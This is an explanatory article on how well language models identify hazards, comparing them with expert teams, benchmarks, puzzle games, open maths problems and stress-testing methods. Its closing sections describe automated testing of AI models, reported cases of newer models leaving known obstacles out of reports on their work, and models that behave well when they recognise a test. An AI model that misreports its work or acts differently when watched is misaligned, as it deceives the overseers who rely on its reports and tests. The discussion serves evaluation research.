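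Language models can do better when given clear rules. Under the machinery standard ISO 13849, the required level of protection depends on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. Six reasoning models tested in 2025 were most reliable when the prompt contained these rules, and they made almost no mistakes on hazards worded in the standard's own style. Free-form step-by-step reasoning made their answers less stable. SAFARI's prompts contained solved cases and a short description of the format, so fuller rules might have raised its scores. But models would still have to judge how the rules apply to each situation, and the standard has no rule for deciding whether a particular driver, 33 metres from a pedestrian, has time to stop.

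### What company records, smaller steps and automatic checks add

The simplest way to use an LLM is to ask it for a list of hazards. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* argues that this doesn't suit safety engineering, partly because the answers often lack a consistent structure. Yet when Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering from 2023 to 2026, they found that 38 used prompting as their main method and another 26 discussed ideas without fully building a system. The same faults recurred across the prompting studies, including duplicate entries, weak safeguards and failures to identify rare hazards.

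Fifteen of the papers mainly used retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. This gives the model facts it could not have learned in training because they are in a company's private files, such as customer complaints.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) gives an idea of how much such records can help. An LLM wrote reports on engine faults, with and without information from an existing FMEA. With it, the reports covered 70.6% of the relevant chains of cause and effect, compared with 34.3% without. Unsupported statements also fell by about a fifth. The task was to explain a fault that another program had already detected, which is easier than predicting what might go wrong with a new product. The measure also gave credit only for causes in the FMEA, so the improvement shows that the model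 became better at using recorded knowledge. That knowledge would still have helped with the dehumidifier hazards that ChatGPT 4 left out.

Breaking the analysis into smaller steps helped in the STPA experiment, but the wording of each step involved a trade-off. Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 38 commands using a plain question, a general prompt that told it to act as a safety expert, and a template that spelled out the parts of an unsafe command. The template raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over the plain question and 6 over the general prompt, but it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than the general prompt. The general prompt may be the better choice for a first list of hazards, because an expert reviewing the list can delete wrong entries but may never notice that some are missing.

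Tetteh and colleagues used ordinary software to structure more of the analysis. In their STPA tool, the model first proposes who or what controls the system and which commands they give. The software then creates a blank entry for each of the four ways each command could be unsafe. If the dehumidifier had three controllers with two commands each, there would be 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 entries. The model has to fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a category by accident.

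A model can still leave a command out of the diagram, and the analysis then has no entries for that command. This helps explain why five models from 2024 and 2025 produced such different amounts of output for the same three systems: an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a landing controller for drones. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. The researchers measured coverage by searching for keywords rather than having experts judge each command, so the longer analyses could contain more real hazards, more padding or both.

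The tool also checks its own output. It rejects vague words such as "adequate", compares any safety standard the model cites with a list of real ones, and blocks the final report until someone fixes the errors or gives a reason for overriding them. To test the written rules behind these checks, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation. Adding 21 rules specific to safety analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general principles about being helpful and honest made almost no difference. Such checks can catch a standard that doesn't exist, but they would probably pass the sentence in which a blocked vent increases airflow, because its form is correct.

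A second model might catch that error. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe a growing number of systems in which one LLM writes the analysis and another challenges it, though researchers have tested many of them on only a few examples. A second model can also add hazards that the first one missed, as the differences between ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity suggest. A second model helps less when both miss the same hazard. For example, none of the four systems that Collier and colleagues compared mentioned that the battery in a bath toy could leak and burn a child.

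## Do AI systems find hazards that human experts miss?

In at least one experiment, LLMs identified valid security threats that experts had left out of finished analyses. But a second analysis of any system tends to find hazards that the first one missed, even when people do both, so a fair test has to compare the model with another team of people. Researchers measured how much the findings of such teams differ well before LLMs were available.

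### How far two teams of experts agree

In 2009, two teams of staff from the same English hospital trust each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into similar steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists, so either team alone would have missed 33 that the other listed.

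The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many failures neither team found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the two teams searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the same reasoning gives:

total ≈ (first list × second list) / overlap = (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147

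The two lists together contain 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures, so an estimated 64 or so would be missing from both. But some failures are more obvious than others, and when both teams list the obvious ones, the larger overlap makes the estimate too low. It would be too high if the teams described the same failure so differently that nobody matched the two entries.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the same teams' work with the trust's incident reports. In the three years to January 2009, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents with these antibiotics. Nine were of types the teams had not listed, and seven of those were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. A consultant who read the finished analysis noticed that it also left out other failures, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight.

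Omitted doses were a recorded hazard, since the trust's own database contained reports of them. The teams presumably knew that nurses sometimes miss a dose, but neither team listed it. Shebl and colleagues concluded that such teams need sources of information besides their own experience. Software is good at searching old reports, so an LLM that only repeated the record could have improved on both teams. But twenty-two incidents are a small sample, and hospital staff don't report everything that goes wrong.

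*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result from a clinic for patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks and had the same facilitators. One group spent two hours on a brainstorming method built around "what if" questions and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a hospital version of FMEA and listed 72. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other, and neither list overlapped much with the risks that the clinic had already found through accident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

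The two groups differed in both method and membership, so the experiment can't show which caused the gap. Members of both groups were also new to hazard analysis, and more experienced teams might agree more. But professional analysts can differ widely too. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven European teams, including one from Britain's safety regulator, analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams had the same documents and agreed on common assumptions. Some looked for deviations in the process, as in HAZOP, while others started from a possible accident and worked back to its causes. Teams that ranked scenarios by probability largely agreed on the order, but their ranking could differ completely from that of teams that did not use probabilities. Estimates of how often accidents would happen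 also differed greatly.

An expert list is a sample of the hazards that experts could name, so it is very likely incomplete. If a model adds valid hazards to the list, that confirms the list was incomplete.

### Forty hazards from experts, fifty from a model

Suppose experts list 40 valid hazards for a product. A model lists 50, of which 28 match the experts' list. Reviewers examine the other 22 and find that six are real. If only matches count as correct, the model's precision is 28/50, or 56%. Including the six new hazards raises it to 34/50, or 68%. Of the 46 hazards now known, the experts found 40 (87%) and the model found 34 (74%).

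The experts found more hazards than the model, including 12 that it missed, but the model found six that they missed. A company that used both lists would have all 46 hazards, but would also have to read 16 invalid entries. For this purpose, how much each list adds to the other matters more than which is longer. These percentages don't measure severity, so the model's six additional hazards might all be trivial, or might include the only one that could kill somebody.

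The result depends heavily on the reviewers. If they were more lenient and accepted 12 of the 22 unmatched entries, there would be 52 known hazards, and the experts and the model would each have found 40. The experts' clear lead would become a tie, even though both lists stayed the same. Reviewers who know which entries came from a machine may be stricter or more lenient with them, so a careful test would mix the two lists and hide the source of each entry.

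Even the 28 matches involve judgment. When two of the researchers in the warfarin study separately compared the clinic's two lists, they agreed only moderately on what counted as a match (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For example, one group had written that staff might be unaware of a patient's transport needs, and the other that staff might be unaware of a patient's special requirements. The researchers eventually called this a partial match. Under a stricter rule, each group would have appeared to find more hazards that the other had missed.

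The experts listed 40 hazards and the model listed 34, with 28 on both lists. The same fish-counting formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 34 / 28, or about 49. The two lists together contain 46, so two or three hazards might be on neither. This result is reassuring only if the model and the experts searched independently. If the model learned from the same textbooks as the experts, both may overlook the same hazards, and the formula can't reveal that.

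### Threats missing from finished analyses

*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of comparison with real documents. An Italian security company supplied short scenarios from more than 50 risk analyses it had completed over five years. In one scenario, a company released a login system that its own programmers had built and nobody had tested. For each scenario, the models and two human experts had to name the threats and vulnerabilities under an Italian military security standard from 1995. The standard is not freely available online, so the models could not simply have memorised it.

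Three senior reviewers then compared the answers on 58 test scenarios with the original analyses. They counted a threat as an addition if the original analysis lacked it and they agreed it was legitimate. Some models worked alone, some could retrieve text from laws and standards, and one was fine-tuned, meaning it had extra training on the company's past scenarios and their correct answers.

| Who did the analysis | Scenarios with a valid addition | Precision | Recall |
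|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 46% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 67% | 47% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0% | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 37% | 49% | 92% |

On average, the plain models added something valid in about 18% of scenarios and the models with retrieval in about 52%, while the people added nothing. Esposito and colleagues conclude that LLMs can discover risks that humans could not.

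That conclusion is too strong, first because the two human analysts had much less experience than the reviewers. One was a junior system administrator with three years' experience and the other a cipher operator with five, while the reviewers had between 15 and 45 years. More experienced analysts might have found some of the missing threats, since the reviewers could evidently recognise them once a model had listed them. The result does show that the company's finished analyses, which experts had written and clients had accepted, left out valid threats.

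The highest figure in the table is also partly due to indiscriminate warnings. GPT-3.5 with retrieval had a recall of 100%, so it never wrongly called a scenario safe. Its accuracy was exactly equal to its precision, at 46.8%. With perfect recall and some false alarms, the two can be equal only if the model never correctly called a scenario safe either, so it reported a risk in every case. A system that always warns will sometimes be right where an expert was silent, but more than half of this one's warnings were wrong, even after the reviewers had credited its valid additions.

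GPT-4's results are more persuasive because it did not flag a threat in every scenario. In about a quarter of the scenarios, it alone added a valid threat, with a precision of 57%. A company could probably accept that precision, since GPT-4 took about 20 minutes for its analysis, while the two people took two and a half and three and a half hours. Someone would still have to sort the valid warnings from the invalid ones, but this took the three reviewers only 33 to 50 minutes each.

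The additions were probably known threats that analysts had not thought to apply to the systems being assessed, rather than new kinds of threat. Esposito and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it named a threat or vulnerability that was not in the standard's tables, so a new kind of threat would have risked being counted as an error. For the replication argument, this means that an AI system can find risks that experts missed while repeating only what is on record, but it does not show that LLMs can find unrecorded hazards.

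### Why did the fine-tuned model add nothing?

The fine-tuned model's zero seems to support EPIC's position. This model learned from the company's past analyses, matched them better than any other model, and never went beyond them. Its training rewarded it for reproducing those analyses, so it might have lost the ability, or at least the tendency, to suggest anything else.

But the same model scored zero on two other measures. The reviewers judged none of its answers comprehensive (capturing the risks in the scenario) or actionable (letting a reader understand the threat and do something about it). The zero for comprehensiveness is hard to reconcile with a recall of 98%. Esposito and colleagues do not explain the zeros, but they mention telling the model to reply in a format resembling JSON, a data format for software. A reviewer who received only a code for a threat and another for a vulnerability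 might reasonably have refused to call the answer comprehensive, and such a format would have left little room for an extra threat.

The format explanation is only an inference, and the human experts' results complicate it. Reviewers found none of the experts' answers actionable either, yet rated 53% of them comprehensive. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking the fine-tuned model, in ordinary language, what other threats a scenario contains. If it named valid ones, the format would explain the zero. If it named none while the plain model named some, the training would have narrowed what it could find. Until someone runs this test, the fine-tuned model's zero is weak evidence for either explanation.

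### When the danger lies in what happens next

Many risks only become visible when the assessor thinks one step ahead. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 455 pictures, each paired with a request that sounds harmless but would be dangerous to follow because of something in the picture. For example, someone might send a photograph of a dehumidifier with a wet towel over its vent and ask how to start it from their phone. An answer that only explains the app could help cause a fire.

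Gemini 3 Pro performed best of the 13 models, but it failed to identify the hazard in 29.7% of cases. GPT-5.1 failed in 34.5%, and some smaller models failed in more than 80%. A version of Gemini 3 Pro that reasoned for longer before answering did worse, failing in 40.9%. Two other LLMs scored the answers, so the exact figures also depend on their judgment.

These are not typical miss rates. Wen and colleagues deliberately kept cases in which leading models had failed, much as an examiner might keep only the hardest questions. The more informative result is how the rates changed when the researchers changed the prompt:

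| Prompt | Gemini 3 Pro missed | GPT-5.1 missed |
|---|---|---|
| The harmless-sounding request | 29.7% | 34.5% |
| The request plus a safety policy for that kind of danger | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| A request that states a harmful aim | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The models could evidently recognise most of the dangers but often missed them unless the wording pointed to them. The policy had an even larger effect on Gemma 3 12B, a small model whose miss rate fell from 53.6% to 2.9%. A company could provide such wording by writing policies for its own products. However, each policy in the test was written for the category of danger in the picture, and nobody assessing a new product knows that category in advance.

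Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, found the same gap between knowing about a hazard and noticing it. Their test, PaSBench, uses pictures or written logs of 416 everyday scenes, such as a person leaving a heater on. The model has to warn the person before an accident happens, without being asked about safety. The hazards come from popular safety books and government websites, so all of them were already recorded.

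Google's Gemini models performed best. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right risk in 71% of its answers about pictures and 64% of its answers about logs. Yuan and colleagues ran every scene 16 times, and the model missed the risk at least once in 45% of the picture scenes and 55% of the logs. Yet when they turned the underlying facts into true-or-false questions, it got 87% right, or 94.5% counting answers that accepted the fact with reservations. When they showed it a log whose risk it had missed, together with the relevant safety rule, it identified the violation in about three-quarters of cases.

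The hospital teams had the same problem, since their members must have known that staff sometimes omit doses. Yuan and colleagues suggest that experts compile a list of common risks for a model to check one by one. Many human assessors also use checklists to avoid forgetting hazards, but a checklist can contain only hazards that somebody has already recorded.

Both benchmarks mainly compare models with other models, so they don't show whether people would notice more. Human scores exist for a related test, R-Judge, which involves judging whether a record of an AI agent's actions contains a safety risk. Esposito and colleagues cite scores of 89% for people and 73% for the best of nine models. Companies have released stronger models since all three tests, so today's miss rates may well be lower. Every scene in PaSBench contains a risk, so a model that warned about everything would never have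 been penalised for false alarms.

### What a second or third model adds

If one model misses a quarter of the hazards, it seems sensible to run it again or use another one. Repeated runs of the same model help at first. The small and fairly weak model GPT-4.1-nano found about 30% of the PaSBench picture hazards on a single attempt. Over 32 attempts, it found 112 of the 128 hazards at least once, but another 96 attempts added only five more.

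If every hazard had the same 30% chance of being found on each attempt, 32 attempts would almost certainly have found them all. The remaining 11 must have been much harder for this model to find than the rest. More attempts work well for hazards that a model notices only sometimes, but do little for those it hardly ever notices. They also add invalid entries that somebody has to read.

A different model helps more if it misses different hazards. LLMs from different companies may miss many of the same ones, because the companies train on much of the same public text. The table below shows the effect of such shared misses when there are 46 real hazards and each model finds 34 of them on average. In the first column, the models miss hazards independently of one another. In the second, no model ever finds eight of the hazards, and the models miss some of the other 38 independently.

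| | Independent gaps | Eight shared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Found by one model | 34 | 34 |
| Found by both of two models | about 25 | about 30 |
| Found by at least one of three models | about 45 | about 38 |
| Total estimated from two models' overlap | 46 | 38 |

If the models share the same gaps, adding a third or even a tenth model would not raise the count above 38. In the last row, the two lists also agree so well that the fish-counting formula puts the total at 38, so the pooled list looks complete even though it is missing eight hazards. A manager who saw three models return nearly the same list could easily take their agreement as confirmation that the list is complete.

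There is little evidence on how often different LLMs miss the same hazards. The comparison of four systems by Collier and colleagues can't settle this, because their reference list of hazards probably came largely from the systems' own answers and so would be unlikely to include one that all four missed.

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, provide some evidence that LLMs share a tendency when estimating risks, though not when listing hazards. They asked 50 security professionals and five LLMs, each from a different company, to rate cybersecurity scenarios from 0 to 10. The LLMs consistently gave lower ratings than the professionals. Averaging several models' ratings does not correct an error that they all make in the same direction.

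It is less clear that the LLMs underestimated the risks, as Pinto and colleagues say, because they treat the professionals as the standard, and human analysts can overestimate risks. The hospital teams gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, while staff who reported real incidents of the same types had recorded no harm or only minor harm. The staff had seen how those cases turned out, whereas the teams may have been imagining the worst.

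A company may find more hazards by giving models different information than by adding more models. Potts and colleagues recommend that human teams combine several methods and data sources, and the same advice probably applies to LLMs. The company could give one model the complaints file and another the control diagram. The models would then have different information about the product, even if they had been trained on the same public text. A team of people also remains useful as a source of different information, because some of what its members know about a product or a hospital ward has never been written down.

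### Testing a model on accidents that came later

Reviewers can disagree about whether a hazard on a list is real, but an accident shows that it is, which makes a stricter test possible. Researchers would choose an accident that happened after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. They would give the model only documents from before the accident, such as the design, the manual and early complaints, and ask it to list the hazards. Without internet access, the model could not have read the investigation, so if it named the cause, it would have predicted the failure rather than recalled it.

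None of the LLM studies above did this. Esposito and colleagues relied on reviewers' opinions about old analyses, while Wen and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues built scenes around hazards that somebody had already described. The comparison of FMEA lists with incident reports comes closest in form, but it tested people, and the incidents had happened before the teams met.

A model that lists 500 hazards will include many accident causes by luck, so the test should limit every list to the same length, say 20 entries. Vague entries can also match by luck, because "overheating" would fit the cause of many fires. Researchers could measure this by also checking each accident against the list that the model wrote for a different product. If the list for the product involved includes the cause in 40 of 100 accidents, and the list for a different product includes it in 25, only the difference of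 15 is evidence that the model learned something from the documents about the particular product.

Hindsight can also bias the test through the choice of documents. A researcher who knows that laundry blocked the vent may include the one complaint that mentions laundry, so somebody who does not know the cause should collect the files. The model's stated training cutoff may also be unreliable, because developers often continue to train a model after its main training. The researchers should first ask the model about the accident in a separate session.

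A team of experts would need to do the same task with the same documents and the same limit of 20 entries. If the model named 40 causes and the experts named 45, the number of causes that only the model named would be more useful than either total. The researchers should also report recorded, recombined and unrecorded hazards separately. Most accidents probably repeat a known type, as the omitted doses did, so a model could get a high overall score without naming any new mechanisms.

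The safest version of this test would start before any accident has happened. A company could ask a model and a team of experts to assess every new product, seal both lists, and open them whenever something goes wrong. Nobody could then have chosen the documents with the accident in mind, and no accident report could have reached the model. The test would still measure only the hazards that the lists miss, because a listed hazard that has caused no accident may be invalid, or rare, or may have led an engineer to fix the product. It would also be slow, especially for unrecorded hazards, which can take decades to discover, as ozone loss from CFCs did.

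## Can a system go beyond its training data by testing its guesses?

A company that seals a list of hazards may wait years for an accident to confirm any of them. A system with a test bench can try to cause the failure under safe conditions and measure what happens, which gives it information that its training text need not contain. Some of the best evidence for EPIC's premise that a model can only replicate patterns from its training came from models that answered questions without testing anything, so that evidence may not apply to systems that can run tests.

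### Familiar problems with one rule changed

Researchers can separate reasoning from recall by changing one rule of a task that models do well. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The method is the same, but far fewer texts contain worked sums in base 9.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared GPT-4 and other LLMs on ordinary and altered versions of the same tasks. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, even when asked to reason step by step. A separate check showed that GPT-4 usually understood the changed rule, so misreading the question did not fully explain its lower scores. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) also found lower scores on altered versions of familiar mathematics problems.

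These results gave critics good reason to distrust a model's assessment of an unfamiliar product. But the models still beat chance on most of the altered tasks in the 2023 study, which would have been hard to do by reciting answers to the ordinary versions. The studies therefore showed that LLMs of that period were less reliable on unfamiliar problems, but not that they could only repeat their training data. Companies have since replaced those models, and researchers have developed tests in which they don't tell the model the rules.

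### Games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. At each step, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the task to physics, because the player has to guess the rules, act on the guess and revise it after each observation. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

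Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score was about 0.5% at launch and 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It was tested with the standard harness, the software around the model that ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% on the standard harness, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

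The harness, the software that runs the model, can affect results as much as the model itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with these settings. A low score can therefore result from the model repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning.

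A high score can also be misleading if people have built the answer into the harness. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-built for such games, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had supplied the strategy, and it did not transfer to the unfamiliar game.

Astra worked out much more for itself. In one test, ARC Prize let it write and run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. In the runs with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It could not have done this by trying every possible move, because each wasted move counts against the player.

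The games are evidence that a model can discover rules nobody gave it, but weaker evidence that those rules were unlike anything in its training. Developers may have trained their models on similar games after March, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that models can overfit even a careful benchmark once training data target it. ARC Prize notes that its games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. Each game also has a built-in goal, whereas nothing signals when someone assessing a dehumidifier in a bedroom has found its worst hazard.

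### Two open problems out of 68

Mathematics offers a stricter test of novelty, because researchers can choose problems that nobody has solved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and hard enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each of five AI models got one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access and a budget of $300. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof.

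GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Neither problem had been solved before, so Astra could not have memorised a solution. One of them, posed by Erdős and two colleagues, was about colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. They suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours are enough if every finite part is close enough to needing two, so a system that repeated the experts' recorded opinion would have given the wrong answer.

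However, a new result may not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts can take a long time to tell how much is new. Quanta Magazine describes another AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. The nearest equivalent in risk assessment is a recombined hazard, one made of known parts in a new combination. These proofs are good evidence that a model can find new combinations of known parts, but much weaker evidence that it can find unrecorded hazards.

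Success was also rare. Sixty-eight attempts at up to $300 each produced two solutions for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The total leaves out failed attempts that nobody published, so it is not a success rate. Similarly, a company's count of the hazards its AI system found doesn't give a success rate if the company doesn't say how many the system missed.

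An automatic check can make a system practical to use even if it is wrong most of the time. Astra's 66 failures in the main test cost money, but no mathematician had to read them, because Lean accepts only complete proofs. The HAZOP worksheets that LLMs wrote had no automatic check, so an expert would have had to read every scenario.

### Propose, run, keep, vary

A risk assessor can get the same benefit by combining a source of guesses with a checker, such as a temperature alarm. For the phone-controlled dehumidifier, the search might go like this:

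1. The system proposes a scenario, such as a towel over half the vent in a room at 25°C.
2. It runs the scenario on a test bench or in a simulator.
3. The checker reports the highest temperature inside the machine and whether it passed the safety limit.
4. The system keeps the scenarios that failed or came closest to failing.
5. It varies them, for instance by covering more of the vent or warming the room, and runs the new versions.

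An LLM is useful in the first step because it has learned from ordinary writing about towels, bedrooms and people who forget things. But even a program that chose settings at random could, by measuring the motor's temperature, discover that a particular combination overheats it. The system can therefore find this risk without any dehumidifier fires in its training data.

How many tries it takes depends on how rare the failure is. If a share p of scenarios exposes the failure and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries finds it is

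P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one scenario in 1,000 exposes the failure, the probability of finding it in 3,000 tries is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Those tries take 50 minutes in a simulator at one second each, but 125 days on a single real machine at an hour each, which is why companies prefer to search in simulators.

That calculation assumes that the checker detects every failure. If it detects only a share q of them, p becomes p × q. The table shows the chance of finding the one-in-1,000 failure with three different checkers.

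| Tries | Registers every failure | Registers one in ten | Cannot register this harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 0% |

More tries can make up for an unreliable checker, but not for one that measures the wrong thing. A system that checks its guesses only with a thermometer won't discover that a stranger can switch the machine on through its radio link, however many towels it tries.

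Steps 4 and 5 can make the search much faster than random guessing. Suppose the motor overheats only when the vent is fully covered, the room is hot and the fan is worn, and each condition has an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing in a random scenario. Random guessing would need about 1,000 tries on average to find all three together. But if each condition alone raises the temperature a little, the system can find them one at a time, in about ten tries each, or 30 in all. This doesn't work when a failure gives no partial warning, as with a fault that occurs only when two signals arrive in the same millisecond.

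A search this persistent will also find faults in the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom's proof checker has to guard against submissions that prove a similar but easier statement, or redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. A simulator has the same weakness if, for example, it models a towel as a perfect seal and reports fires that no real towel could cause. The company should repeat every simulated failure on a real machine before it redesigns anything. This removes false alarms, but it can't find real failures that the simulator missed.

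### Searching for likely collisions between aircraft

Aviation engineers used this kind of search before LLMs were common. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that gives pilots instructions when aircraft come too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers tested a prototype in a simulator, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines failure as two planes passing within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

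Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. A simulator can easily produce failures by making pilots and sensors behave so badly that no system could keep the planes apart, but engineers learn little from such cases. The search adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of what happens at each time-step and looks for the failure path with the highest total. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, that path is the most probable one.

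Suppose one near-collision requires three slightly unusual events, each with a probability of 0.1. Their combined probability is 0.001, and their natural logarithms add up to about −6.9. Another requires two ordinary events, each with a probability of 0.5, and a sensor error with a probability of 0.0001. Their combined probability is 0.000025, and their logarithms add up to about −10.6. The search ranks the first path higher. An engineer who looked only for dramatic malfunctions might never have considered that path, because each of its events is only slightly unusual.

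The simulator was too complicated for the search software to control everything in it directly, so the software chose the seeds for the random number generators instead. A seed determines the whole sequence of "random" events that follows, which means engineers can run the same seed again to reproduce a near-collision and study it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the search found several categories of near-collision, which the researchers passed on to the ACAS X team. Their results also contributed to the case for certifying the system. This is a more concrete success than a good benchmark score, because the engineers responsible for the system received specific failures to examine.

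The researchers also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. This kind of search can look for situations that one system handles well and the other handles badly. The comparison gave the researchers more confidence that ACAS X would improve safety. A manufacturer could assess a new feature in the same way, by running each scenario on two dehumidifiers, one with remote start and one without, and searching for cases in which only the one with remote start overheats. That would focus the search on risks that the feature adds rather than those that every dehumidifier has.

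Comparing the two machines in simulation would work only if the simulation includes the owner, who could see the laundry when starting the old machine by hand. If the simulator contains only a motor, a vent and a towel, both machines overheat in the same scenarios, and comparing them reveals no difference. The aircraft simulator included models of pilots, aircraft and sensors, so it could reveal failures that depended on how the simulated pilots behaved, but not habits that real pilots have and the simulated ones lack.

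### Unknown flaws in a web browser

Software suits this kind of search especially well because the system can test the actual product instead of a simplified model. A common method is to feed a program unusual inputs, such as damaged files, and watch for crashes or attempts to use memory that the program should not touch. A crash is easy to detect and a fairly reliable sign of a bug. An AI system can also read the code first and concentrate on the parts that look weak, which avoids many of the wasted tries that come with random inputs.

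PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security model OpenAI released in 2026, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the browser Firefox during tests. Firefox has been public for more than twenty years and anyone may read its code, so many people had already had a chance to find these flaws. If the count is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can only repeat what earlier reviewers found. The count doesn't show how many false reports people had to discard or how many serious flaws the model missed.

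The 81 flaws were previously unknown, but they could all be new examples of known types, because security specialists have catalogued types of software flaw for decades. Finding such examples is different from discovering a new kind of harm, though they would still be worth finding because an attacker needs only one working flaw.

Crash testing would also have missed the privacy hazard in the public feed of Meta's AI app. The feed published people's chatbot questions, as it was built to do, and nothing crashed. Catching that failure automatically would have required a test of whether strangers could read posts that their authors believed were private. The program's code records who can read a post, but not whether its author believes it is private.

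### When the product under test is an AI model

Developers also use automated searches to find unexpected behaviour in AI models. One model invents situations and plays the user, for example by giving the model under test a task it cannot finish honestly. Another model or a set of rules then scores the conversation. The system keeps the situations that led to bad behaviour and varies them.

This could reveal behaviour that no developer intended and no incident report contains. But the checker is less reliable than a thermometer or Lean, because somebody has to describe bad behaviour in words and a model has to recognise it. If the description mentions lying, for example, the checker may still pass a model that misleads its user by leaving something out.

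OpenAI found this kind of behaviour in its own evaluations. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. An evaluation that checked only whether each statement in a report was true could easily have missed these omissions. Comparing the new models with an earlier one showed what had become worse, as comparing ACAS X with TCAS did.

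Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may behave differently because it recognises a test. The same OpenAI report found more signs of this "evaluation awareness" in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only one in 10,000 tests, and the chance of catching the behaviour in 3,000 tests falls from 95% to about 26%. Developers could make up for that by running ten times as many tests. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the behaviour, and developers would have to look for it in records of real use.

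### Somebody has to decide what to measure

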